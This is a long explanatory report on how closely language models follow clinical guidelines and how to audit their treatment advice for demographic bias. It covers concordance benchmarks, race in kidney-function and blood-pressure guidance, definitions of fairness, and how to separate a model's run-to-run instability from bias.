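|---|---|---|---|
| MedGUIDE | Pick the next step for a written case | 64.4% | GPT-4.1 |
| Chen, Jiang and colleagues | Apply a supplied guideline to a written case | 75.8% | Qwen3-235B |
| Chen, Jiang and colleagues | Do the same, but ask for the patient's details | 45.4% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| CPGBench | Write the next reply in a conversation | 63.2% | GPT-5 |
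| CancerGUIDE | Find the treatment from a real patient's record | 36.4% | GPT-5 and o3 |

The scores come from different tasks and can't be averaged into one rate. Of the studies in the table, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (August 2026) tested the newest models. With the guideline in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right decision in 75.4% of 7,458 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 65.1% and GPT-5.4 in 63.1%. Stronger models have come out since. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used two of them, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to help write software for applying guidelines, but they tested only small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

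The set-up can change a model's score substantially, even on identical cases. Chen, Jiang and colleagues report a score of 60.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B, while Lu and colleagues report 83.2% on the same 7,458 cases. Lu and colleagues had the benchmark's decision trees as well as the guidelines, which may explain part of the gap.

In CPGBench, the eight models detected 71% to 90% of the recommendations but followed only 22% to 63% of them. The recommendation is already in the conversation, so a model can detect it by reading carefully, without knowing the guideline. Tan and colleagues therefore overstate what the detection test measures when they call the difference between the two rates a gap between knowing and doing. Naming the source does require knowledge, and even GPT-5 gave the right title only 30% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest detection rate, but it was tested on conversations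 it had written itself.

The team also separately analyzed 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could cause death or severe harm within hours or days. Every model followed these slightly less often than the full set. GPT-5's rate was 61.3%, compared with 63.2% on the full set, and Llama 3 8B's was 16.7%, compared with 21.8%.

More reasoning does not reliably increase agreement. In CancerGUIDE, GPT-5 matched the oncologist's treatment in 32.2% of cases with minimal reasoning, 36.4% with medium and 33.9% with high, differences within the margin of error. Medical training doesn't reliably help either. The five medical models in MedGUIDE all scored below 50%, although most were built on older general models.

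### Why agreement falls on real records

GPT-4.1 scored 64.4% on MedGUIDE and 29.8% on CancerGUIDE, though both tests use NCCN guidelines. A MedGUIDE question gives a short description of the patient and a few options, while the records in CancerGUIDE average about 55,000 characters and lead to 48 different treatments. In CancerGUIDE, a model has to find the relevant facts in the record and work out the stage of the cancer before it can use the guideline.

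Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured how much the form of a patient's record affects models' treatment recommendations. They studied 80 patients at a Berlin heart centre with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Doctors can replace the valve in open surgery or insert a new one through a blood vessel with a catheter. The centre's heart team, a group of specialists, had chosen surgery for 24 patients and the catheter for 56.

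The researchers gave nine models either the original medical reports or a short summary written by doctors, each with and without a summary of the European guideline. They ran every prompt ten times and measured agreement with the heart team by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A model that always recommended the catheter would agree with the heart team on 70% of patients, but its kappa would be 0 because chance agreement would also be 70%. Kappa matters here because most of the models leaned towards the catheter when they worked from the original reports.

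When models were given the original reports, the highest kappa was 0.22, from DeepSeek-R1. When they were given the doctors' summaries and the guideline, the highest was 0.63. Under those conditions, the GPT-4 models and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as a simple program that follows the guideline's flowchart. Some errors on the original reports were serious. PaLM 2, an older Google model, recommended the catheter for a 56-year-old man at very low surgical risk because of "severe frailty" and previous heart surgery, neither of which he had.

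Doctors prepared the summaries by filling in a template of the characteristics that the heart team records at its meetings, so they had already picked out the relevant facts. According to Roeschl and colleagues, extracting these facts is usually the most laborious part of the work. A hospital that has to extract them by hand could use the flowchart program and get the same result without made-up facts.

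The reports were in German, which may have lowered the scores, and some of the models were already old in 2025. But the same problem appears in earlier work. Roeschl and colleagues cite Hager and colleagues' 2024 study of emergency patients with abdominal pain, in which models made more accurate diagnoses when the researchers withheld relevant information. The models also did poorly when they had to gather information step by step.

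Newer models still do worse when they have to ask for each fact about the patient. When Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested this, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 75.4% to 45.4% and GPT-5.4's from 63.1% to 23.7%. Part of GPT-5.4's drop was due to format, since it completed only 75% of the conversations in the required way. But even if every unfinished conversation was counted as wrong, GPT-5.4 was right in only about 32% of the ones it finished.

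Real patients are also less orderly than written cases. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, gave seven models clean cases and then messier versions of them. Five of the seven models correctly identified the most urgent problem in 39 of 40 clean cases. In another part of the test, the patient's story contradicted the medical findings. For example, a patient might deny drinking when blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol. GPT-5 abandoned 27% of the judgements it had got right on the clean version, and DeepSeek abandoned 6%.

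Some of the mistakes may be detectable. Unell and colleagues ran models on each record several times and found that a model was right more often when it kept giving the same answer. They trained a simple classifier on this consistency and on agreement between models. Given one correct and one incorrect recommendation, the classifier rated the correct one higher about 80% of the time.

### Does supplying the guideline help?

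Putting a guideline's text in the prompt can help a model that doesn't know the guideline or learned an old edition. In the bipolar study by Perlis and colleagues, this more than doubled agreement with specialists. When Li and colleagues added the relevant decision tree to each MedGUIDE question, GPT-4.1's score rose from 64.4% to 77.5% and o4-mini's from 60.8% to 78.3%, but DeepSeek-V3's barely changed, from 59.6% to 60.1%. Training models further on the trees, instead of including them in the prompt, made little difference for most.

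In these experiments, the researchers had already chosen the right guideline. In practice, software usually has to search a collection of documents and insert the passages that look relevant into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search can fail. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B scored 68.8% on MedGUIDE when prompted directly with the guideline and 51.7% when relying on retrieval. On a set of lung cancer cases in Chinese and English, retrieval lowered agreement with the reference treatment plan in four of six comparisons.

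Too much guideline text also lowers agreement. In the same study, the full system scored 65.5 out of 100 for agreement when the model received only the guideline section for the patient's situation, and 49.8 when it received all nine sections.

A model can misapply a guideline even when it has the right text. The best model that Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested still reached the wrong decision in 24% of cases. Lu and colleagues therefore left the decision to an ordinary program. In their system, the language model reads the record and fills in a form, the program applies the guideline's rules to the form, and the model writes up the result. Given the same patient details, the program picked the right section of the guideline in 79.9% of lung cancer cases. The best result from a language model was 59.5%, with the guideline's rules in the prompt. The study used only small models, so it is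 unclear whether the largest current ones would close that gap.

In the Berlin study, adding the guideline to the original reports raised DeepSeek-R1's kappa from 0.22 to 0.40 but made little difference to the other models. Those models struggled mainly with the patient's record, which the guideline can't help with.

### When the guideline is the wrong standard

A high concordance score means less when the guideline is out of date. According to *GUIDE* (2026), which presents a tool for writing guidelines, the bodies that issue them typically take more than two years to update one. During that time, a model that correctly recommends a newly proven treatment loses marks. Once the guideline is updated, models that still follow the previous edition are rightly marked down.

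To tell such cases apart, a test has to include both editions of the guideline. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), clinicians received the old recommendation, the new one and the model's answer for 300 cases. They judged separately whether the answer reflected the change and whether it was clinically correct, since an answer can reflect that the advice has changed and still get the new advice wrong.

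Testing only on recent guidelines does not solve the problem. GPT-4o followed some CPGBench recommendations published after its release, but Tan and colleagues examined 20 of these cases and found that new editions often repeat old advice. For instance, both the 2022 and 2024 editions of US flu vaccination guidance recommend a yearly vaccine for everyone aged six months or older. Following a new guideline is therefore weak evidence that a model's knowledge is up to date.

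Guidelines also differ between countries. French and British guidelines, for example, give different advice on depression. A model that gives a German patient sound American advice can fail a test based on German guidelines. Models' knowledge of guidelines also seems to vary by country. In CPGBench, GPT-5 named the right guideline more often than the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 for most regions, but not for mainland China. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026), which trains models to follow guidelines, warns that the guidelines it uses come mainly from high-income countries and can include disputed distinctions between demographic groups.

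Sometimes the right decision is to depart from the guideline. If a 70-year-old at low surgical risk refuses open-heart surgery, a catheter valve may be the best choice left, but it would still count as a mismatch with a guideline that favours surgery. Unell and colleagues had oncologists trace what the guideline recommends rather than score models by the treatments patients received, because those treatments often reflect the patient's wishes, the drugs available or the hospital's own rules. This makes the standard clearer, but it also counts justified exceptions as errors.

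Concordance doesn't help when the guidelines recommend more than a doctor has time for. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem using a 2017 survey of 137 US primary care doctors. The survey describes two patients with several health risks. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 13 preventive services for the first and 12 for the second. The doctors rated how likely they were to bring up each service in a 40-minute visit and in a short visit with five minutes for prevention.

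Seven models answered the same survey 137 times each, in the role of doctors with matching ages and experience. Their rankings were close to the doctors', with an average correlation of 0.83. Where at least three-quarters of the doctors would bring up a service, or at most a quarter would, the models' answers followed the same pattern in 94% of comparisons. Where the doctors were split, the models' answers were also split in only 21% of comparisons, probably in part because each model gives much the same answer every time.

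In the short visits, where doctors were divided over advice on diet, exercise and weight, 38% of doctors rated it highly, compared with only 8.8% of the simulated doctors. Doctors already give this advice too little priority relative to its benefit, according to the survey's original authors, and the models gave it even less. However, in three of the four scenarios, four of the seven models chose services that gained more years of life per service than the doctors' choices did, partly because the models chose fewer services. All of these choices agree with the guidelines, so a concordance score could not have shown either result.

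### How often do doctors follow guidelines?

Doctors don't always follow guidelines either. McGlynn and colleagues estimated in 2003, from interviews and medical records, that US adults received about 55% of the care recommended for them. Many of the doctors in the French depression survey also departed from guidelines. By contrast, Roeschl and colleagues reviewed their heart team's 80 decisions and found no substantial departures from the European guideline. The specialists on that team met to discuss each patient and had a guideline-based procedure for doing so.

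Comparing the 55% with GPT-5's 63% in CPGBench doesn't show that the model does better, because the 55% covers care that patients actually received, while the 63% covers replies to invented patients. Some of the real patients missed care because they declined it or couldn't get it.

CancerGUIDE comes closest to comparing models directly with specialists. Two oncologists independently read 11 of its 121 records and chose the same treatment for seven (64%), while the best models matched an oncologist on 36% of all 121. That suggests a real gap between models and specialists, but with only 11 patients, the true rate of agreement between oncologists could be anywhere from about 31% to 89%. The oncologists' disagreement also means that any model would probably fall short of a perfect score, since the answer key for most patients is one oncologist's reading of the record, and a second might well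 have read it differently.

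## What would count as unbiased treatment advice?

A concordance score is an average over patients, so it can hide differences between groups. A model that follows the guideline for 64% of its patients might do so for 80% of the men and 48% of the women, which nearly everyone would call biased. Other cases are harder to judge because "unbiased" can mean at least four things, and the same answers can be unbiased in one sense but not in another.

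### Four definitions

In the formulas below, *x* is the written case apart from the patient's group, *a* and *b* are two groups, such as men and women, and *R* is the model's recommendation. The formulas compare probabilities because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

The strictest definition is identical treatment. For the same case, each treatment *r* must be equally likely whichever group the patient belongs to:

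P(*R* = *r* | *x*, *a*) = P(*R* = *r* | *x*, *b*).

Researchers test this with a counterfactual audit, which gives a model the same case several times and changes only the patient's stated identity. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran one on diagnosis in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*. They wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial work-up, and asked four models for the five most likely diagnoses for a man and for a woman. The two lists named different diagnoses in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. Some of this difference is probably random variation between runs, since the lists diverged more at higher temperatures.

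Equal concordance is less strict. The answers may differ, as long as the model follows the guideline equally often in both groups. If *G*(*x*) is the set of treatments the guideline recommends for the case, then

P(*R* ∈ *G*(*x*) | *a*) = P(*R* ∈ *G*(*x*) | *b*).

Studies of diagnosis apply the same idea to accuracy instead of concordance. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026) made 108 comparisons between racial and ethnic groups for three models working from text, including GPT-5. Four differences were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about five, so the results are little evidence that accuracy depended on race or ethnicity.

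Equal error rates go further by separating the two kinds of mistake. Suppose that treatments run from least to most intensive, and that the guideline accepts anything between a lower limit *L*(*x*) and an upper limit *U*(*x*). The model must then undertreat both groups equally often, and overtreat them equally often:

P(*R* < *L*(*x*) | *a*) = P(*R* < *L*(*x*) | *b*) and P(*R* > *U*(*x*) | *a*) = P(*R* > *U*(*x*) | *b*).

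The last definition permits differences, but only where they are clinically justified. If *D*(*x*) is the list of differences that clinicians would defend for the case, then

P(*R* = *r* | *x*, *a*) ≠ P(*R* = *r* | *x*, *b*) only if (*r*, *a*, *b*) is in *D*(*x*).

Someone has to draw up that list, and much of the argument about bias in medicine is about what belongs on it.

### How the definitions come apart

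Suppose a guideline accepts either individual therapy or guided self-help for mild depression. Among patients with the same symptoms, a model recommends individual therapy to 80% of men and 40% of women, and self-help to everyone else. Every answer agrees with the guideline, so concordance is 100% in both groups and the model overtreats and undertreats nobody. Only comparing the recommendations themselves reveals that the model recommends individual therapy to men twice as often as to women.

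Equal concordance can also hide mistakes that run in opposite directions. Here a second model advises 100 men and 100 women in pain:

| | Right treatment | Too much treatment | Too little treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Women | 80 | 0 | 20 |

Concordance is 80% for both men and women. But twenty of the 100 men get stronger drugs than they need, along with the side effects, and twenty of the 100 women stay in pain. A researcher who reported only concordance would miss this difference and call the model fair.

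A model that recommended watchful waiting for every patient with severe depression would meet all four definitions, so equality is worth measuring only alongside concordance with clinical guidelines.

With real patients, some kinds of equality can be mathematically incompatible. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) discusses this result, known as the impossibility theorem. Suppose that 50 of 100 men need a drug, but only 20 of 100 women do. A model recommends it to 50 men, of whom 40 need it, and to 20 women, of whom 16 need it. In both groups, the model recommends the drug to 80% of the patients who need it, and 80% of its recommendations are right. But it also recommends the drug to 20% of the men who don't need it (10 of 50) and only 5% of the women who don't (4 of 80). An imperfect model can't make all three percentages equal across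 the groups when the share of patients who need the drug differs between them.

A counterfactual audit avoids this problem because both versions of a case describe the same illness and therefore the same need, whereas patients in hospital data may differ in need. Adibi and Sadatsafavi argue that neglect of the theorem has made clinical research less efficient. They examined seven documents in which medical societies reconsidered the use of race in their equations, and none used the vocabulary of fairness research or cited its main conferences.

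### When identical advice is wrong

Valproate, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, can cause serious birth defects, so a doctor who would prescribe it to a man may need to choose something else for a woman who could become pregnant. A model that recommends it equally to both gives dangerous advice, even though it would pass a test of identical treatment.

Common blood pressure drugs raise the same problem. NICE's hypertension guideline recommends starting a white 35-year-old without diabetes on an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, two related classes of drug. But it warns against both for women who are pregnant, breastfeeding or planning a pregnancy, unless the drug is absolutely necessary.

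However, NICE tells doctors to treat women of childbearing potential according to its general recommendations, and makes an exception only for those who are considering pregnancy, pregnant or breastfeeding. A model that steers every young woman away from ACE inhibitors therefore also departs from the guideline. To apply the exception correctly, it needs a vignette that states whether the patient is in one of these groups, as well as her sex.

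Housing can matter in the same way. Under the standard plan, a man leaving hospital with an infected leg wound keeps the leg raised, changes the dressing daily, stores his antibiotic in the fridge and expects a call from a nurse. If he sleeps on the street, he may be unable to do any of this, and it may be better to keep him in hospital longer or find him a place to recover. An audit that counted every difference in advice as bias would penalize a model for recommending that extra care.

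### Kidney function before and after 2021

Guidelines have distinguished between patients by race, and some still do. The best-known example is the estimate of kidney function. A laboratory measures creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, and uses an equation to convert the result into an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. Persistent values below 60 usually mean chronic kidney disease, and doctors also use the estimate to choose and dose drugs.

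The equation that the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published in 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 mg/dL, it was

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 (if Black).

According to ACP Internist's *NKF-ASN task force issues final report on use of race* (2021), this could make a Black patient's kidneys look healthier than they were. In September 2021 the task force, from two US kidney organisations, told all American laboratories to drop the race factor at once and adopt a refitted equation. For the same man, the new one is

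eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age.

Britain had removed the factor a month earlier but kept the 2009 equation. NICE continued to recommend CKD-EPI, without any adjustment for ethnicity (UK Kidney Association, 2021). NICE's update history lists one later revision, in November 2021, on other matters. The UK Kidney Association (2022) told clinicians not to switch to the American refit when calculating the risk of kidney failure, because researchers had validated that calculation with the 2009 equation.

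The three rules give these estimates for a 60-year-old man with creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL:

| Rule | White man | Black man |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with the race factor | 54 | 63 |
| 2009 equation without it (UK) | 54 | 54 |
| 2021 equation (US) | 58 | 58 |

Under the old rule, the white man has an eGFR below 60 and the Black man with the same blood test does not. This difference can change treatment, because the current US blood pressure guideline counts an eGFR below 60 as a reason to prefer an ACE inhibitor or ARB. Each of the newer rules gives both men the same estimate, but the two rules' estimates differ because the American refit also raised the estimate for white patients.

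The UK Kidney Association's *Rationale and recommendations for implementation NICE CKD Guideline 2021* objects that the adjustment assumes everyone who identifies as Black shares the same ancestry. NICE's *Equality impact assessment* records that the committee wanted doctors to assess each patient's result individually. The change has since spread to prescribing in the United States, where the National Kidney Foundation wants doctors to use the 2021 equation for decisions about medicines, according to Healio's *National Kidney Foundation consensus* (2025).

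Adibi and Sadatsafavi count at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity. Medical societies have removed race from equations for kidney function, lung function, cardiovascular risk and the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies refused to remove it from calculators of risk in chest surgery and of fractures from osteoporosis, because they judged that the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved patients.

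Removing race from an equation also leaves a judgement behind. Doctors compare a patient's lung function with the value an equation predicts for a healthy person. Older equations predicted less for a Black patient than for a white patient of the same age, sex and height, while the 2022 replacement predicts one value for both. Adibi and Sadatsafavi measured how far that value had moved towards the old white one:

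*φ* = (new prediction − old Black prediction) / (old white prediction − old Black prediction).

For Black adults in US survey data, *φ* was about 0.62. If the old equations predicted 3.0 litres for a Black patient and 3.5 for a white one, the new equation would predict about 3.3 for both. This amounts to counting 62% of the gap as damage from things like pollution, hazardous work and poverty, and the rest as normal variation. If the true share is higher, doctors using the new equation will still miss lung disease in some Black patients.

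### First-line blood pressure drugs

On blood pressure, the current British and American guidelines disagree about race. NICE last reviewed its guideline in February 2026 and still uses family origin. Adults under 55 start on an ACE inhibitor or ARB unless they are of Black African or African-Caribbean origin, in which case they start on a calcium-channel blocker, as do all adults of 55 and over. (Anyone with type 2 diabetes starts on an ACE inhibitor or ARB. For Black patients, NICE prefers the ARB.)

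The American guideline of August 2025 lists four first-line drug classes for high blood pressure, according to the American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025): thiazide-type diuretics, one type of long-acting calcium-channel blocker, ACE inhibitors and ARBs. Doctors choose among them based on the patient's other conditions. The NYC Health Department's *2025 Health Advisory #27* (2025) stresses that race is no longer a factor in this choice and calls on all doctors in the state to stop prescribing by race.

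Suppose an auditor asks a model about two 45-year-olds without diabetes who each need one drug. The only difference between them is that one is white and the other is Black and of Caribbean origin. Ramipril is an ACE inhibitor, and amlodipine is a calcium-channel blocker.

| Model's answers | Under the NICE guideline | Under the US guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Ramipril for the white patient, amlodipine for the Black patient | Both concordant, difference justified | Both concordant, difference unjustified |
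| Amlodipine for both | Concordant only for the Black patient | Both concordant, no difference |

The first pair of answers counts as good practice under the guidelines used in London but as racial bias under those used in New York, so an audit has to name the guideline and edition it uses to judge bias, just as a concordance study does.

Some evidence supports the British approach. King's College London's *First UK study to confirm that ethnicity matters for hypertension treatment* (2025) reports a trial that gave each of 829 Black, South Asian and white participants several treatments. The groups differed significantly in their response to single drugs and to pairs of drugs. Black participants also had lower levels of renin, an enzyme that helps regulate blood pressure, and this may explain part of the difference. The chief investigator concluded that NICE is right to consider ethnicity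 when choosing a single drug. NICE says it is monitoring research on this question.

The American position can hold even if the groups respond differently on average. The New York advisory argues that prescribing by race failed to improve blood pressure control or reduce inequality, and that one drug is often not enough for patients of any race. For readings of 140/90 or above, it advises considering two drugs of different classes from the start, which makes it less important which drug comes first. An average difference between groups is also a rough guide to any one patient. If renin explains the difference, a blood test might eventually guide the choice better than family origin does. The King's researchers name such markers as their next goal.

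### Debunked claims about race

Differences in treatment advice that rest on false biology should not count as justified. Between May and August 2023, Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Claude nine questions, five times each, and had two doctors check all 45 answers from each model (*Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, 2023).

All four models produced some debunked, race-based content. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes included race in the equation for estimating kidney function and gave false claims about Black people's muscle mass as the reason. All four models described racial differences in skin thickness that don't exist. GPT-4 put "normal" lung function 10–15% lower for Black people, but no model mentioned race when the question left it out. All four correctly rejected the idea that white people have larger brains.

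Some of these mistakes came from out-of-date medicine. ChatGPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, the month in which the US task force replaced the kidney equation, so the model had learned almost entirely from text that treated the race factor as correct. Outdated training data doesn't explain the claims about skin. Omiye and colleagues also counted any bad answer as notable, which is reasonable when looking for dangers but doesn't show how often users would get a bad answer.

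Later tests found improvement on some questions. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (2024) put the same nine questions to Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model. The model's answers on lung capacity, brain size and the genetics of race contained no inappropriate claims. Other errors from the 2023 study remained. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025) found that ChatGPT's answers on kidney function still contained racial bias.

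Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured the size of the kidney error. They invented 20,000 patients, each with an age, sex, creatinine level and race (Black or white), and asked three models to estimate each patient's kidney function. They then fitted the CKD-EPI formula to the answers to find the factor for Black patients. It was 1.227 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1.008 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.153 for GPT-4, which is almost exactly the abandoned 1.159.

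A model can apply the old correction to a patient's numbers even when nobody asks it about race or equations. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's factor, a blood test result that gives an estimate of 54 for a white man gives 66 for a Black man. All three models are old, but Gemini's result shows that models of their generation could already avoid the error.

Models can also misrepresent race by exaggerating real patterns. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 invent patients with 18 diseases. The models overrepresented Black people by a median of 44% and 31%, respectively, compared with US statistics. The study tested for stereotypes rather than treatment advice, but a model that misrepresents who gets a disease may suggest that diagnosis too readily for some patients and too rarely for others.

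### Counting only some of the differences

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, propose a way to separate bias from plain clinical error. For each case, clinicians would agree on an acceptable-action band, the range of choices they consider defensible. The researchers would then count only the pairs of answers in which both fall inside the band:

within-band flip rate = pairs with both answers in the band but different / all pairs with both answers in the band.

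Suppose the case is a sprained ankle, and the band contains an anti-inflammatory drug and a weak opioid. A model answers 100 pairs of prompts that differ only in the patient's race. In 70 pairs both answers are in the band, and in 14 of those they differ, so the rate is 14/70, or 20%. Each of the 14 differences is between two acceptable treatments, so neither answer is wrong on its own. (Part of any flip rate comes from a model's inconsistency rather than the patient's identity.)

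The measure misses the worst cases. If the model offers a white patient a weak opioid and a Black patient nothing, the second answer is outside the band and the pair is excluded from the calculation. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge this and would also report the direction of differences across all pairs. A developer could also improve a model's score by making the model worse, since borderline answers pushed out of the band are no longer counted. Bellibatlu and colleagues would therefore not rank any model that falls below set minimums, including one for general capability.

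A harder problem is that the bands come from published decision rules, which come from the same health systems whose inequalities prompted the audits. If the accepted treatment for a condition is too weak, a model can undertreat every group without any of its recommendations falling outside the band.

The measure has been defined and programmed but not yet used. One geriatrician has reviewed four draft bands, two of them outside her specialty, and Bellibatlu and colleagues don't count her review as approval. Their program will not compute the rate until clinicians have settled the bands.

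Auditors also list in advance which differences are clinically defensible, so that nobody can invent a justification after seeing the results. Each exemption applies in only one direction. For patients with limited English, for example, auditors would report an earlier follow-up appointment or more referrals without calling the difference bias, but a later appointment or fewer referrals would still count against the model. Exempting differences in both directions would excuse the inequalities the audit is meant to find.

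The researchers also left out some exemptions deliberately. They allow no difference in pain relief or urgency based on insurance. They include no entry for age, because hospitals are known both to underestimate how ill older people are and to treat them too aggressively at the end of life, and an exemption in either direction would hide one of these harms. The entries are the researchers' own judgements, and no panel of clinicians has confirmed them. An audit of blood pressure advice in Britain would need an entry for calcium-channel blockers in Black patients, which an American audit would have to leave out.

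### Equal treatment or treatment adapted to need

One argument for identical treatment is that a label is weak evidence about a person. A homeless man may have a friend with a fridge, and two Black patients in London may have almost no recent ancestry in common. Another argument is that adapting care to a patient's social position can itself be a form of bias. The French doctors who added psychotherapy less often for manual workers could have described this as fitting treatment to the patient. Requiring identical treatment excludes that justification, and it is much easier to test.

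The case for adapting treatment is that a standard plan usually assumes a patient with a home, a phone, some money and fluent English, so giving everyone that plan helps those patients most. NICE reminds health services of their duties to advance equality of opportunity and reduce health inequalities, as well as to eliminate unlawful discrimination. The risk calculator behind the American blood pressure guideline leaves out race but can include deprivation in the patient's postal area. Someone in a poor area may therefore get a higher risk score, and a drug sooner, than someone with the same readings in a rich area. This adjustment also relies on a group average, since a wealthy person in a poor area gets the same one.

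Whether an adjustment is fair can also depend on the decision it is used for. Adibi and Sadatsafavi point out that a 1978 US workplace rule required a race correction for lung tests of cotton workers, to stop employers from rejecting Black applicants for lower readings. In a clinic, the same correction can make a sick Black patient look healthy and delay treatment.

The two views differ little when a case states the need itself. Few people would object if a model changed a plan because the patient had nowhere to keep insulin cold. People on both sides would probably also agree on whether many differences give a patient more or less care. A model that offers the man in the shelter individual therapy and help with housing gives him everything the homeowner gets and more. Neither view supports offering him a workbook instead of a therapist because he is homeless.

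A conflict remains when adapting treatment to a patient's circumstances means giving up some benefit. A doctor might give a homeless man a simpler drug instead of a slightly better one that requires regular blood tests. That could be a realistic choice for him or second-class care, and the best way to find out is to ask him whether he could get to the tests.

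## How can a test tell bias from a model's own inconsistency?

A counterfactual audit counts how often a model's answer changes when the researcher changes only the patient's stated group. But some answers change even when the researcher sends the same text again. An audit has to separate these two kinds of change to find bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues list no earlier audit that measured both for the same decisions.

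### The steps of an audit

The researcher starts by writing a case and freezing it, so that the symptoms, test results and question stay the same word for word. The next step is to choose a decision with a clear yes or no, such as whether to admit the patient to hospital. The researcher then adds a short description of the patient, makes a copy that differs only in the patient's group, and sends each version in a new conversation so that the model can't see its earlier answer. Each case yields a pair of answers, and the flip rate is the share of pairs that differ:

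flip rate = pairs with different answers / all pairs.

A developer can update a model in the middle of a study, so Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend running the prompts about men and women in random order instead of all the prompts about men first.

Keeping a case constant is harder when the model acts in several steps. In the researchers' own experiments, the model judged how urgent the case was, ordered tests, read the results, decided on admission and intensive care, prescribed painkillers and wrote up the visit. The researchers fixed the test results in advance, so two patients who had the same tests got the same results. But if the model ordered different tests for them, it made its later decisions with different information.

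Patient descriptions can also differ in ways the researchers didn't intend. An earlier version of the design added "with limited English proficiency" for some patients and nothing for the others, so the longer sentence alone could have changed the answer. The researchers now describe every patient as having either "full English" or "limited English". They also run controls with medically irrelevant details, such as eye colour or an invented nationality. If eye colour changes the advice as often as race does, the change in wording is probably the cause.

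### How often does a model disagree with itself?

The instability floor is the share of paired answers that differ when the prompts are identical. To measure it, Bellibatlu and colleagues ran sixteen invented cases ten times each and scored six yes-or-no decisions. Their software listed the model as Claude Haiku 4.5, which they couldn't verify. Ten runs give 45 pairs of answers. If the model recommends admitting a patient in seven runs and not in the other three, 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 pairs differ, and the floor for that decision is 47%.

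Over all cases and decisions, the floor was 8.7%, but it varied a great deal between decisions:

| Decision | Instability floor |
|---|---|
| Move to intensive care | 2.2% |
| Prescribe any opioid | 2.5% |
| Refer the patient | 7.5% |
| Rate the case as highly urgent | 7.6% |
| Admit to hospital | 14.2% |
| Advise caution with controlled drugs | 17.9% |

The 17.9% may partly reflect a vague question, since the researchers gave the model no criteria for when to advise caution. In 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, the model gave the same answer all ten times, so all the inconsistency came from the other 21. An auditor who compared a 14% flip rate for admissions with the 8.7% average would suspect bias, even though the model was simply inconsistent about admissions.

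Across six models, the average floor ran from 2.5% for Qwen3 4B to 23.7% for Phi-3 Mini. These are the two smallest models whose size is public, so an auditor can't guess a model's floor from its size. With sixteen cases, the floors for single decisions are quite uncertain. The true floor for intensive care, for example, could be anywhere from 0 to about 7%.

The best current models are more consistent, but their answers still vary between runs. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, used 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital and ran each version of each case three times at a temperature of zero. GPT-6.2 Astra gave the same leading diagnosis all three times in 95.1% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 in 93.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon in 92.0%. Some of the differences between runs may have been only in wording, and models may be more or less consistent when choosing a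 treatment than when making a diagnosis.

A small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues shows how misleading a flip rate can be without a floor. They used four cases with six decisions each. When they changed the patient to a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, 6 of the 24 decisions changed. A flip rate of 25% looks alarming, but sending the original description again changed 5 of the 24. (The researchers later found that they had worded one of the original prompts differently, which affected both counts, so the pilot supports no conclusion about race.)

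### Why a ten-point gap barely changes the flip rate

Subtracting the floor from the flip rate is a poor way to isolate bias, for a reason that Bellibatlu and colleagues derive.

Suppose the model admits the patient with probability *p* in one version of a case and *q* in the other. Two runs of the first version differ if one is a yes and the other a no. This can happen in two orders, so the floor is 2*p*(1 − *p*). The floor for the other version is 2*q*(1 − *q*). One run of each version gives different answers with probability

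*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*.

The average of the two floors is

*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*) = *p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*².

Subtracting the average floor from the flip rate leaves *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*², which is (*p* − *q*)². Therefore

expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (*p* − *q*)².

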